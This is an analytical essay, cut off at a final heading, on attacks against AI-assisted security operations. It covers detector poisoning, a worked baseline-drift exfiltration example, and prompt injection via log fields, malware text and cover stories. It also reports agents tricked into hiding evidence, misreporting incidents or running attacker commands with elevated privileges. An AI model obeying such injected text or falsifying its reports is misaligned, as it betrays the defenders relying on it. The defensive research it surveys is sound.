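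The scans may understate the protection the products offer, because they examined files at rest and did not test monitoring of running programs. At the example firm, an attachment that evaded the file detector would still have to contact its unfamiliar server, and the firewall would still log the connection.

How much protection extra layers add depends on whether they miss the same files. If three layers each miss 20% of altered files, 0.8% get past all three when the failures are independent, and 20% when every layer misses the same files. *PhantomCall* changes the structure of the code and little else, which may be why the other layers still worked. Scano and colleagues altered permissions, names, text and function calls, which could make several kinds of detection fail at once. On this evidence, a laboratory evasion rate is a poor estimate of how often malware will get past a whole product,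 but it is still a good reason not to rely on one layer, or on several that examine the same features.

### Poisoning through public malware collections

Detectors go out of date even when nobody attacks them. The Android detectors that McFadden and colleagues trained on apps from 2021 missed 36% of other malware from that year, 64% from 2022, 87% from 2023 and 95% from 2024. Vendors therefore have to retrain their detectors on a steady supply of labelled files, some of which may come from attackers.

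Many developers get both training files and labels from services such as VirusTotal. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) exploited a difference between antivirus engines and machine-learning detectors. An engine may depend on a few particular bytes, while a learned detector uses broader patterns. Changing those bytes can reverse the engine's label while barely affecting the patterns the detector uses. A detector trained on enough of these files learns to classify files very similar to the original malware as harmless. The attacker can then use the original malware, which still works because it has not been altered.

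The researchers labelled files with 13 antivirus engines and trained eight detectors on them. They chose 60 targets, half of them malware and half harmless programs. For each target, they added 100 poisoned files, about 0.06% of the training data, or 3.7% for all 60. On average, the detectors then misclassified 92% of the targets. Their average F1 score on ordinary files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points, so a routine accuracy test would probably not reveal the attack. The attack still had a success rate of 82% against the best of six defences.

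The experiment assumed that the developer would collect the poisoned files. On the real VirusTotal, only half of the attack clearly worked. Altered harmless programs went from no detections to an average of 25.9, well above the ten or so at which developers commonly label a file malicious. Altered malware fell from 52.4 detections to 29.4, still far too many to pass as harmless. The practical danger Yang and colleagues demonstrated is therefore that a detector learns to block legitimate software. One of their targets was the main scanning process of Kaspersky's antivirus program, and a detector that blocked it would help attackers by stopping the antivirus scans.

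Some attacks do not need false labels. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) describes attackers who add correctly labelled files containing a chosen pattern to a shared feed. The detector may learn to associate the pattern with harmless software, and the attacker can later put the pattern in malware.

Filtering new files before training can limit poisoning, but it can also discard clean files. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) found in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* that mislabelled malware amounting to 2.85% of the data cut a detector's sensitivity from 94.7% to 86.0%. Their filter, which accepted a file only if three models agreed on it, stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered files. It also rejected 15.5% of the clean files, which a vendor that wants to keep up with new malware may be reluctant to lose. The most lightly altered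 poison did the most damage, although Dolejš and colleagues describe it as easy to detect too.

Resetting the poisoned detector's threshold might have recovered much of the sensitivity it lost in that experiment. The detector still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost as well as before, but its threshold had risen from 0.60 to 0.79 and its false-positive rate had fallen. Resetting the threshold would not help against an attack like Yang and colleagues', which affects only chosen files.

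### Poisoning through analysts' labels

A SOC also produces its own training data. *REFINE* (2026) describes a triage system that learns from analysts' decisions to escalate or dismiss alerts. Its design assumes that nobody manipulates the alerts or labels. An attacker with a foothold in the example firm might break that assumption without access to the labelling screen. They could repeatedly trigger a rule with harmless activity, let the analysts correctly dismiss each alert, and use similar activity for a real attack once the system had learned to dismiss such alerts.

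Automatic retraining could worsen the effects of wrong labels. In the system described in *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026), analysts can add or correct labels in a shared store. Each day the system tests its classifiers against these labels, and if accuracy falls below 90%, it trains and deploys new classifiers. If more than a tenth of the labels in every category were wrong, a perfect classifier would fail this test, and the system would replace it with one trained on the errors. Accuracy is averaged over categories, so a few wrong labels in a small category could have a large effect.

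I inferred these attacks from how the systems work, and I do not know how often they would succeed against a real SOC. An obvious precaution is to test each new model on a fixed set of carefully checked labels that daily work cannot change.

### A slow shift in what counts as normal

An anomaly detector flags activity that differs too much from normal. Because normal activity changes, many detectors keep updating their baseline from recent data. An attacker can exploit this by changing behaviour gradually.

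Suppose a server at the example firm uploads 100 GB every night. The detector averages the last 30 nights and flags any upload more than 20 GB away from that average. An attacker who controls the server wants to send 140 GB in one night, which the detector would flag. So on the first night the attacker sends 120 GB, the most that is allowed. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) gives the rule for updating such an average:

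new average = old average + (new reading − reading it replaces) / *n*

Here *n* is 30, so the average rises by 20/30 GB, to 100.7 GB, and the next night's limit is 120.7 GB. The attacker sends exactly that amount and repeats the process each night.

| Night | Upload (GB) | New average (GB) | Next night's limit (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120.0 | 100.7 | 120.7 |
| 2 | 120.7 | 101.4 | 121.4 |
| 10 | 126.9 | 107.8 | 127.8 |
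| 20 | 137.3 | 118.5 | 138.5 |
| 22 | 139.8 | 121.1 | 141.1 |

On night 23, the attacker can send 140 GB without an alert. By gradually increasing the transfers over the previous 22 nights, the attacker has already sent about 634 GB of extra data out of the firm. A detector with a fixed average of 100 GB would have allowed 440 GB of extra data over the same period, so updating the average let the attacker take about 194 GB more.

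The attacker in this example had to replace 22 of the 30 readings, but the share can be much smaller on real network traffic. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) tested 20 kinds of attack and found that the attacker needed to overwrite between 0 and 35% of the original number of training points. These tests assumed that the attacker controlled the new data. Other people's ordinary activity, when mixed in, pulls the average back and slows the attack.

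More recent work suggests that a detector may give no partial warning of a slow change. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), detection rates jumped from about 0% to about 100% once the drift passed a threshold strength, which varied between detectors. The tests used simulated control tasks rather than security data, so the result may not carry over to a SOC.

The firm could also compare each night with an average saved months earlier, which would have flagged the server on the second night. But this comparison would also flag every server whose workload had grown for ordinary business reasons, and someone would have to check those alerts.

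## Instructions hidden in logs, alerts and malware

When an intrusion raises an alert at the example firm, a language model reads it first, so the attacker can try to influence the model through text in the alert. Each web request has a field called the user agent, which normally names the browser that sent the request, but the sender can put any text there. An attacker probing the firm's public website for weaknesses could replace the browser's name with a note claiming that the security team has approved the activity. The web server would log the note, the SIEM would raise an alert about the probing, and the model would read the note with the rest of the alert.

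A successful injection against an assistant produces a wrong label, a misleading summary or bad advice. The same text could do more damage if an agent reads it, because the agent might run a command that the attacker suggests.

### How an outsider's text reaches the model

The systems in this example are working as intended. Servers record what an attacker sent word for word because investigators need to know exactly what it was. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes a system for investigating intrusions into cloud storage, explains that whoever requests a file chooses much of the text in the resulting record. Accurate records therefore carry the attacker's words to every program that reads them. The SIEM may rename the fields but keeps their contents, so the assistant receives the attacker's text intact, alongside its real instructions.

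Attackers can hide instructions in many log fields. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists the user agent, the web address, the body of a web request, the domain names a machine looks up and the username in a login attempt. The username is logged even if the login fails, so the attacker doesn't need an account. *LogJack* (2026) adds error messages, because applications often log the user input that caused an error.

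Attackers can put instructions into logs through their own traffic, whereas prompt injection through a web page works only if someone's AI tool opens the page. Pandey and Bhujang point out that one request can carry both an attack and the text meant to hide it. The attacker usually cannot see the assistant's prompt or answer, but can send many requests with different wording.

### Demonstrations with log summaries

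In September 2025, a consultant at the security company Trustwave, now LevelBlue, described tests of instructions hidden in logs from a web server and a remote login service. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* now includes a third test, on Windows login records. In each test, the injected text instructed a model to change details in its summary without mentioning the change. The first two summaries gave a false source address for the attacker. The third did too, and it also named the wrong computer, a payroll machine, and advised the analyst to investigate the false address.

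The Windows test depended on fitting enough text into a failed login. The documented limit for a username was 20 characters, but Windows logged 120 characters in the username field and another 120 in the domain field. According to LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, the consultant contacted Microsoft before publishing the test. Microsoft decided that the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. The report to Microsoft was about the length of those fields, so the decision is little evidence of how safe its AI products are.

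LevelBlue tested the attack on three unnamed models with a two-sentence prompt, not on a commercial security product. The tests show that the attack is possible, but a product with a more careful prompt might have resisted it.

Tenable, another security company, demonstrated the attack on Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for its cloud customers, which can explain log entries. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes how researchers sent a mock victim's cloud application a web request with injected text in the user agent. The text appeared to end the log field early, so the model treated what followed as something other than log data. When the researchers, playing the victim, asked Gemini to explain the entry, its summary included a phishing link.

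The display hid the injected text unless the user expanded a section of additional details, which made the attack harder to notice. Even if the user didn't select the malicious entry, a general question about recent problems with the application could lead Gemini to read it.

Tenable reported the flaw on 19 December 2024, and Google confirmed it two weeks later, paid a bounty and announced a fix on 5 March 2025. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) rates the flaw as medium severity. Google's fix was to stop displaying clickable links in log summaries, which makes phishing harder but would not by itself stop a log entry from changing the rest of a summary.

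### False authority and forged structure

Pandey and Bhujang measured how often such attacks work, which demonstrations like these do not show. They tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on three tasks: labelling a log entry, summarising it and recommending a response. For each task, they generated 200 artificial log entries, 120 malicious and 80 harmless. The malicious entries recorded activity such as password attacks, suspicious scans and SQL injection, in which an attacker sends database commands through a website. The researchers injected text into one randomly chosen field of each malicious entry.

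They tested four kinds of text:

- **Direct override:** an order to ignore earlier instructions.
- **False authority:** a note that claims to come from someone such as a security administrator.
- **Forged structure:** text that imitates the tool's own format, for example a marker that seems to end the log, followed by a verdict that seems to come from an analyst.
- **Obfuscated text:** an instruction made to look like encoded data.

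They also compared four setups for the assistant. The first had no defence. The second put each field between labels and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases. The fourth used the labels without the filter and restricted the model's output to a fixed format, such as one of three pre-written recommendations.

The table shows the injection success rate for each combination, except those with obfuscated text, which never worked. For the labelling task, this rate is the same as the suppression rate.

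| Task and injected text | No defence | Labelled fields | Labels and filter | Labels and restricted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling: direct override | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Labelling: false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Labelling: forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary: direct override | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary: false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary: forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
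| Recommendation: direct override | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Recommendation: false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation: forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Each rate has a margin of error of up to about nine percentage points, so the small differences may be due to chance, but the large ones are not. Without defences, false authority made the model label 68% of malicious entries harmless. At that rate, if an intrusion at the example firm raised five alerts and the model's errors were independent, the attacker would have about a one in seven chance of hiding all five. The real chance is probably higher, because the same text would appear in each alert.

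GPT-4o mini triages alerts poorly even without injected text. Jajodia and colleagues found that it labelled 75% of alerts correctly in one set and 51.4% in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 96% correctly in the first set. But most of GPT-4o mini's errors there were false alarms. In Pandey and Bhujang's labelling task, it also never called a malicious entry harmless when the injected text was a direct override or was obfuscated. Its ordinary mistakes therefore cannot explain the 68%.

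Averaged over all tasks and kinds of text, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% without defences to 11.8% with restricted output. That average overstates how well the defences work, because a quarter of it comes from obfuscated text, which a sensible attacker would not use. An attacker who chose the best text for each task would still have succeeded 33% of the time on labels, 38% on summaries and 20% on recommendations.

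Another strange result is that restricted output was worse than labelled fields alone at stopping false authority in the labelling task. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a model with only two possible answers is easier to push towards "harmless". But they list three permitted labels and say they applied the restriction after the model had answered. They do not report how the defences affected the 80 harmless entries, so a firm cannot tell from these results how many extra false alarms each defence would cause.

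### Why summaries fare worst

Forged structure changed 96% of undefended summaries but only 17% of labels. Labelling an entry requires one decision, which an obvious sign of an attack may settle. Summarising requires more decisions, such as which facts to include and how certain to sound, and the attacker benefits if the model gets any of them wrong.

A summary is also supposed to repeat the important contents of a record, so a forged verdict may be especially effective. In one of Pandey and Bhujang's examples, a log entry contained an obvious SQL injection attack, followed by a forged end marker and a verdict that the entry was harmless. The model described the entry as routine traffic, which was in a sense an accurate summary, since the forged verdict was part of the record.

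Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which gave attacks on summaries more ways to succeed. An attack on a label succeeded only if the model chose "harmless", whereas an attack on a summary succeeded if the model followed the injected instruction, omitted the attack or reached a harmless verdict that the log contradicted. The broader definition is reasonable because any of these outcomes could mislead an analyst.

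Most of the altered summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. Few called the activity harmless outright, so a monitoring program that looked only for the word "harmless" would have missed nearly all of them. Restricting the output to templates did not solve the problem, because the model could still choose a reassuring one. This matters for SOCs because summaries are among the main reasons to use an assistant.

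### Why another study reported 91.6%

Pandey and Bhujang's 0% for labels with direct overrides measures something quite different from the 91.6% success rate for direct injection that Ali, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reported in *SecureCAI*, although the two figures seem to conflict.

Ali and colleagues use "direct" for attacks typed into the assistant's own interface, while Pandey and Bhujang use "direct override" for a kind of wording in text that arrives through a log. Pandey and Bhujang's direct overrides are therefore more comparable to Ali and colleagues' result for text in logs, which was 87.3%.

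The models also differ. Ali and colleagues' baseline was an unnamed model without safety training, while GPT-4o mini is a finished product whose developer had probably trained it to reject well-known override phrases. Ali and colleagues' other results suggest that such training matters a lot. General safety training reduced the success rate of instructions hidden in logs from 87.3% to 42.7%, and a method that gives some instructions priority over others reduced it to 38.5%.

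Ali and colleagues also defined success differently, counting any output that the attacker wanted, which could include confidential data or malicious code. They took their 15,670 direct examples from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Complying with such a request is a different failure from labelling a malicious log entry harmless.

The results also depend on the mix of attacks. Across their four kinds of text, Pandey and Bhujang's results without defences average 21% for labels and 38% for summaries. The 38% is close to what Ali and colleagues found for logs with safety-trained models. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the studies disagree much less than the figures of 0% and 91.6% imply.

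Older models may well have been as vulnerable as the 91.6% suggests. Pandey and Bhujang's simple simulator, based on earlier research, predicted that direct overrides would hide 92% of malicious entries from an undefended labeller. With the real model, the figure was 0%, which shows how quickly such results can go out of date. Measuring how much each difference contributes would require testing the same text on the same models, with one definition of success.

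Ali and colleagues mainly wanted to test a defence, in which they trained a model to keep an analyst's instructions separate from the material under investigation. The attacks' average success rate fell from 80.4% to 4.3%. However, they give the same total, 51,750, for the training pairs and the test examples, so the model may have seen some or all of the test attacks in training. Four kinds of attack that they left out of training succeeded 7.9% of the time, which is still much lower than the 50.5% for general safety training.

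### Malware that addresses AI analysts

Text aimed at AI tools has also appeared in real malware. An assistant examining a suspicious file reads its code and any text stored inside it, both of which the malware's author can write. In June 2025, someone in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal a Windows program that its author had named Skynet. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a passage in which the program's author tells an AI model to drop its instructions and report that it has found no malware.

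Check Point's *AI Evasion* describes what it calls the first documented malware with prompt injection meant to evade AI detection. The injection failed when Check Point Research tested it on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both models continued their analysis. The malware looked unfinished, and it displayed stolen data on the screen instead of sending it to the attacker.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt from a year later, in which malware for Apple computers contained 38 fake system messages about problems such as a full disk, a lack of memory or an expired login. The messages imitate the format of an AI triage tool. They are meant to make the model stop or refuse the analysis, so the attack doesn't depend on the model judging the malware harmless. SentinelLABS links the malware with high confidence to a group of attacks aligned with North Korea.

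SentinelLABS does not report whether the fake messages worked on any model. It also describes other recent malware designed to disrupt AI analysis, including code with a string intended to stop Anthropic's Claude Code from examining it. Attackers consider the method worth trying, but these cases are not evidence that it has helped them.

### Cover stories and newer models

The Skynet malware used a direct override, the kind of text modern models resist best. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested a subtler approach on 50 malicious Windows files. They added text that never runs, which said that the file was part of a genuine security product and that its suspicious functions were normal for that product. Security products may legitimately monitor the keyboard or capture the screen, so this explanation fitted much of the evidence.

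Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 35 of the original files malicious, but it labelled 30 of those harmless with the cover story added. Direct override text changed none of its verdicts to harmless. The cover story worked better when it fit the file. A shorter version of the security-product story worked on 83% of the files, while a claim that the file was an academic sample worked on 40%. Linux malware resembled security software less closely, and a version of the story written for it produced harmless verdicts for 16 of 40 files.

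Two newer models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, did better. Neither labelled any of the 35 altered Windows files harmless, but GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 of them as less than malicious and Claude Opus 4.7 rated 15 that way. Choi and colleagues count these as downgrades, which could delay an investigation because analysts usually examine the most serious cases first. The count for GPT-5.5 Pro is probably too high, because the researchers chose the files based on Gemini's original verdicts, and GPT-5.5 Pro had rated at least nine files only "suspicious" before the attack.

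Choi and colleagues did not run the altered files to check that they still worked, which is a common weakness in research on malware evasion. However, their attack does not change the executable code, so it is less likely to break a program than many other attacks on malware detectors.

Results for other recent models vary widely. In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) planted text in harmless test programs and asked GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to analyse them. In 35 of 40 cases, the models proposed the unsafe action that the text suggested. They never proposed it for versions without the planted text. But in a later test, which used 16 other programs and presented the evidence as compact, structured records, they proposed it in none of 32 cases. Several things changed between the tests, so the reason for the improvement is unclear.

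Canale (2026) reports the most recent results on alerts in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. He simulated a large technology company and used Gemini models, including Gemini 4, to triage its alerts. He instructed the models to treat every field as untrusted. They removed 90% of the false positives they received, but they also discarded 31 to 44% of the attacks, even without injected text. They discarded more attacks when fields that attackers control contained cover stories.

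An attacker has little need for injection if a tool already discards a third of attacks. These errors also make injection harder to measure, because a researcher has to compare the same alerts with and without the injected text to avoid counting some of the tool's ordinary mistakes as successful injections.

Tests on real alerts gave more encouraging results. *TrustJev* (2026) collected alerts from nearly ten subsidiaries of a company and created 581 versions with injected text, some meant to hide serious incidents and others to make ordinary alerts look serious. A comparison system called Jev classified about 92.6% correctly. The TrustJev system, which separates the company's rules from the untrusted evidence, classified 97.65% correctly. The attacks may have been weaker than those in other studies, and ordinary errors may account for some of the wrong answers.

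Newer models are still vulnerable, although directly ordering them to ignore their instructions seems to have become a poor way to attack them. A SOC that tests its assistant only with such orders may get a perfect result even though a plausible false explanation could still mislead the assistant.

### How much warnings and filters help

The easiest defence is to warn the model. In Pandey and Bhujang's labelling test, marking fields as untrusted cut the success rate of attacks that claimed false authority from 68% to 15%. Santos-Grueiro presented text from programs only as data, which reduced unsafe proposals from 35 to 15 out of 40. Choi and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro that a file's claims about itself needed checking, and harmless verdicts fell from 29 to 15 out of 35. Warnings help considerably, but more than a third of the attacks still worked in the last two tests.

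One reason is that many warnings tell the model not to obey text in a log, but a cover story contains false evidence rather than instructions. A model can treat that evidence purely as data and still accept it as true. Choi and colleagues did tell the model to verify claims, but it had limited means of doing so. For example, the material it received did not show whether a file's digital signature was valid. An analyst at the example firm who read a note about an approved test could ask the security team, but an assistant may have no record to check.

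Repetition can make false evidence look stronger. Santos-Grueiro gave models the output of three analysis tools that had all extracted text from the same place or from a common source. A checking rule that counted each output separately accepted a false claim about the program being analysed in all 32 cases. When the rule counted related outputs as one source, it accepted none. The same mistake could occur in a SOC if an attacker's user agent appeared in a web server log, a firewall log and a SIEM alert. An assistant might treat these as three independent sources that agree, even though the attacker supplied the text in all three.

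Filters are meant to remove injected text before the model reads it. Pandey and Bhujang's filter reduced the success of forged structure in summaries from 75% to 27%, the largest improvement they found from any step beyond labelling. But they wrote both the filter and the attacks, and a real attacker could choose phrases the filter did not contain. Commercial filters may not be much better. *LogJack* tested products from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and an open-source classifier, and log formatting defeated all the input filters.

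A stricter filter may also remove evidence that analysts need. Ali and colleagues tested one that rejects statistically unusual text. It reduced the average attack success rate from 80.4% to 45.8%, but accuracy on ordinary security tasks fell from 91.5% to 75.0%. Malicious code and attack logs contain a lot of unusual text, so a filter that treats such text as a sign of injection will often block material the assistant is supposed to examine.

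Injected text can expose an attacker. A normal browser's user-agent string does not contain a message to the security team, and Choi and colleagues note that genuine software rarely contains explanations of why it is harmless. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes cited such explanations as a reason for suspicion. A SOC could write a detection rule for obvious cases, but it would have to keep the original text for analysts, and a well-written cover story might not trigger the rule.

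## Attacks on agents that can run commands

An agent that accepts a false log entry may act on it before any analyst sees it. Suppose the example firm's agent is investigating the laptop on which the employee opened the attachment. It requests a list of the programs that start automatically. The intruder has added one, with a description that refers to a file with more details about the alert. The agent opens the file and follows its recommendation to run a security check, which is actually the intruder's program.

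### How a sentence becomes a command

An agent can change its plan after each tool result it receives. This makes it more flexible than a playbook, but it also lets anyone who can write part of a result influence the agent's next step. An intruder only has to make a false subtask, such as opening one more file, look like a sensible part of the investigation, so the inserted text need not order anything harmful.

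The software around the model then receives a valid request from an authorised account and carries it out with the agent's privileges. The intruder in this example controls one laptop, but the agent may be able to run commands on every laptop the firm owns. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with few privileges tricks a program with more privileges into acting for them. The attack is also hard to spot afterwards, because the records show the agent's account using a tool it uses all day.

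### An attack on a forensic agent

Nakajima, who works in incident response at the Japanese company NTT DATA, demonstrated such attacks in *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at the 2026 Black Hat Asia security conference. The target was a digital forensics agent, which investigates what happened on a compromised computer. Nakajima connected a language model to Velociraptor, a tool that can collect evidence from an organisation's machines and run commands on them. In the test scenario, the attacker already controlled the Windows machine under investigation.

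The attacker hid text in a scheduled task, a Windows setting that starts a program at set times. Investigators routinely check these tasks because intruders use them to keep their access after a restart. In another version, a web server returned the text when the agent looked up a suspicious connection. The text imitated the end of a data record and then claimed to come from a security administrator, combining the forged structure and false authority that worked best in the log study. The model received Velociraptor's results in JSON, a structured text format that developers often assume resists injection.

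Nakajima showed three outcomes:

- **Hiding evidence:** the agent reported that it had found no threat.
- **Misdirecting the inquiry:** the agent reported a genuine Microsoft Edge update task as suspicious and invented reasons for its verdict.
- **Misusing tools:** the agent gave the attacker remote control of the Windows machine with Velociraptor's elevated privileges, did the same on a connected Linux machine, and sent data to an outside service.

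Misdirection could do more harm at the example firm than in Nakajima's test, because the firm's agent can isolate machines. An intruder who made a healthy server look infected might get the agent to take it offline.

The agent was more likely to recognise an attack that directly told it to run a program than one that misled it in stages. In a staged attack, the text first sent the agent to look at something else as part of the investigation. The harmful step then came in the result of a search that the agent had started.

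Nakajima measured only the hiding attack, with 50 trials for each combination of four models and four versions of the analyst's request, or 800 in total. The most formal request required an answer in a fixed JSON format, and the most casual asked for a quick look and a one-sentence impression. The table shows how often the agent hid the evidence.

| Analyst's request | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
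|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 100% | 34% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 100% | 96% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual request | 98% | 74% | 88% | 0% |

Whether the attack worked depended heavily on the analyst's wording. With Qwen3-235B, a change in wording took the same attack on the same machine from never working to always working. A casual tone does not fully explain this, because Gemini 2.5 Flash completely resisted the attack when the request was casual but not when it was for a brief review.

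None of these models is among today's strongest. However, Nakajima favoured models that an organisation can run on its own computers, because investigators may not want to send evidence to an outside company or may be working on an isolated network. A SOC with the same concerns could well be using such a model. Qwen3-235B, which Nakajima used for the demonstrations, was the most vulnerable of the four.

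Nakajima had given the agent administrator access. Velociraptor also offers an investigator role, which can collect evidence but cannot use functions that run arbitrary commands or act on the central server. Limiting the agent to this role stopped the tool misuse, and Nakajima considers the role sufficient for most forensic work. It did not stop the agent from hiding evidence or misdirecting the inquiry, because writing a false report needs no special permission.

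### Would a fixed format stop a prepared attacker?

Nakajima recommends the fixed format as a defence because it reduced the attack success rate to about 0%, except for gpt-oss-120B, where the rate fell to 12%. But there are several reasons to doubt that it would work as well against an attacker who expected it.

The attacker's text told the agent to answer with a particular sentence, which a model could not do while following the analyst's format. An attacker who expected a structured report could instead ask for a verdict of "harmless", which nearly every report format allows. Nakajima did not test such an attack.

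The format may have favoured the right answer, because it included a completed example with the verdict "suspicious", a confidence of 0.85 and two reasons. A model that followed the example would have appeared to resist the attack. Nakajima reports no trials on clean machines, which would have shown whether the models also called harmless tasks suspicious.

The formal request differed from the others in its format, but it also set out the work in steps and listed what to look for, such as unusual file locations and high privileges. These directions might have protected the model even if it had been free to answer in ordinary prose.

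Restricting the model's output had a much weaker effect in Pandey and Bhujang's log study, where injected text claiming false authority still hid 33% of malicious entries. The text asked the model to label entries as harmless, which was a permitted answer. The restriction also applied only after the model had read the false claim, so it could change only how the model expressed its judgement.

The two results are compatible because a fixed format can block the attacker's words but still let through the verdict the attacker wants. For a SOC that expects attackers to adapt, the 33% figure is probably the better guide, although it comes from one small, older model. *LogJack* cites earlier research in which attacks that were adapted to their targets got past all eight defences tested.

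Nakajima's format may still be worth using because it requires reasons and technical indicators along with the verdict, which gives an analyst something to check. It would do little against tool misuse, because a tool call already has a fixed format and a call to isolate the wrong machine can still follow it.

### Planted commands in cloud logs

*LogJack* measured how often agents try to run commands they find in logs. Its agents find and fix faults in cloud systems rather than do security work, but like SOC agents, they read logs and have tools that can change systems. Of the benchmark's 42 test records, 32 contain planted commands and 10 are harmless. The planted commands would, for example, give an account more privileges, copy data out or run the attacker's code. The agents could request any command, but the test software intercepted the requests so that nothing ran.

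Eight models worked through each record five times in April 2026, giving 160 attack runs and 50 harmless runs per model. The main prompt permitted them to run commands to investigate and fix problems. Another version instructed them to report their findings without carrying out fixes. The table shows the share of runs in which each model issued dangerous commands.

| Model | Planted command, word for word | Any dangerous command | Any dangerous command, harmless records | Planted command, when told not to fix anything |
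|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, but the attacks still affected it. It composed and issued a dangerous command of its own in 31 of the 160 attack runs and in none of the 50 runs with harmless records. Counting only copied commands would therefore make the model look safer than it was.

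Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless records as on hostile ones, so the attacks may have added little to its tendency to issue them. Some of the harmless records described incidents that staff had already resolved and the steps they had taken, and a model can do damage by repeating those steps. These comparisons are rough, because *LogJack* did not match the harmless records to the hostile ones and identified dangerous commands with simple text patterns that nobody had validated.

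Noticing an attack did not always prevent harm. Claude Opus 4.6 detected an injection in 128 of its 160 runs, yet it issued dangerous commands in 25. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a planted command as suspicious and removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address, but issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

As with assistants, plausible text worked better than blunt orders. GPT-4o refused a command labelled as a system override in all five runs. It accepted a different command in all five when the log entry described it as the standard fix for an error, with an invented procedure number. Devstral 2's stated reason for one dangerous command was that the logs documented the solution. In ordinary operations that would be reasonable, since engineers do write fixes into incident records.

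Six of the attacks tried to get the agent to run code supplied by the attacker. Across all eight models, they succeeded in 108 of 240 runs, though never against either Claude model. Adding one sentence to the prompt telling the models not to fix anything cut the total to 8 of 240. Seven of those eight cases came from Llama 3.3 70B, which still had the tool and sometimes didn't follow the instruction. Velociraptor's investigator role is more dependable because the software enforces it regardless of the model's output. The added sentence would also be of no use to the example firm, which bought an agent partly to isolate machines.

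Even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed, an attacker who makes many attempts can have a high chance of succeeding at least once. If an attacker planted ten texts in the logs and each had an independent 8.8% chance of working on Claude Opus 4.6, the chance that at least one would work would be about 60%. Real attempts would not be independent, since a model that resists one text may resist similar ones. But the attacker can choose the texts most likely to succeed, and adding another failed request to a log takes almost no effort.

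Filters on the incoming text caught almost none of the attacks. Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32, Google's caught none, and an open-source classifier caught one and wrongly flagged a harmless record. Amazon's did not inspect the results of tool calls. The filters recognised the same planted text when *LogJack* tested it without the surrounding log, which suggests that the log's timestamps, service names and error codes made it look ordinary.

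The Hacker News describes a related attack, known as Agentjacking, in which the security company Tenet planted a fake bug report in Sentry, a monitoring service that collects software errors. The fake report tricked coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor 85% of the time. This suggests that *LogJack*'s results are not merely a product of its artificial test software.

### Approved commands and human approval

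*LogJack* gave its agents tools that accepted any command, but a finished product may have tighter limits. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM Research's attacks on two commercial agent products in 2025. One product read bug reports on GitHub, a site where developers share and discuss code, and proposed fixes. Anyone who could open a bug report could write text for the agent to read.

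The product's developers had restricted the agent to a list of approved commands and banned some of those commands' options. But some approved commands had little-known features that could start other programs. A malicious bug report could direct the agent to one of these features and so run almost anything through an approved command. A list of approved commands protects a system only if the developers know everything each command can do, and they often don't know this for general-purpose tools.

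The product also required a person's approval before the agent started work. A developer had to tag the report, and the product team regarded the tag as consent to everything the agent did next. But GitHub's formatting lets text in the raw version be hidden on the displayed page. The agent read the raw version, so it could receive text that the developer had not seen when approving the report. A SOC could have the same problem if its analysts approve actions based on a simplified alert screen while the agent works from the full record.

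Weak isolation made the damage worse. The agent ran in a container, a software environment meant to separate it from the rest of the system. From inside the container, Eykholt and colleagues connected to an outside server and reached storage that held copies of code from other subscribed projects, so one malicious bug report could have exposed unrelated projects.

The agent also trusted the report too much, often assuming it was right when an error message in it did not match the code. Attackers could even get the agent to edit its own copy of the code until the false error appeared real. The agent's replies gave detailed feedback on failed attempts, so an attacker could practise on a private project before trying a valuable one. An intruder who plants text in a SOC's logs would rarely get such feedback, but could perhaps practise on a purchased copy of the same product.

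### Friendly Fire

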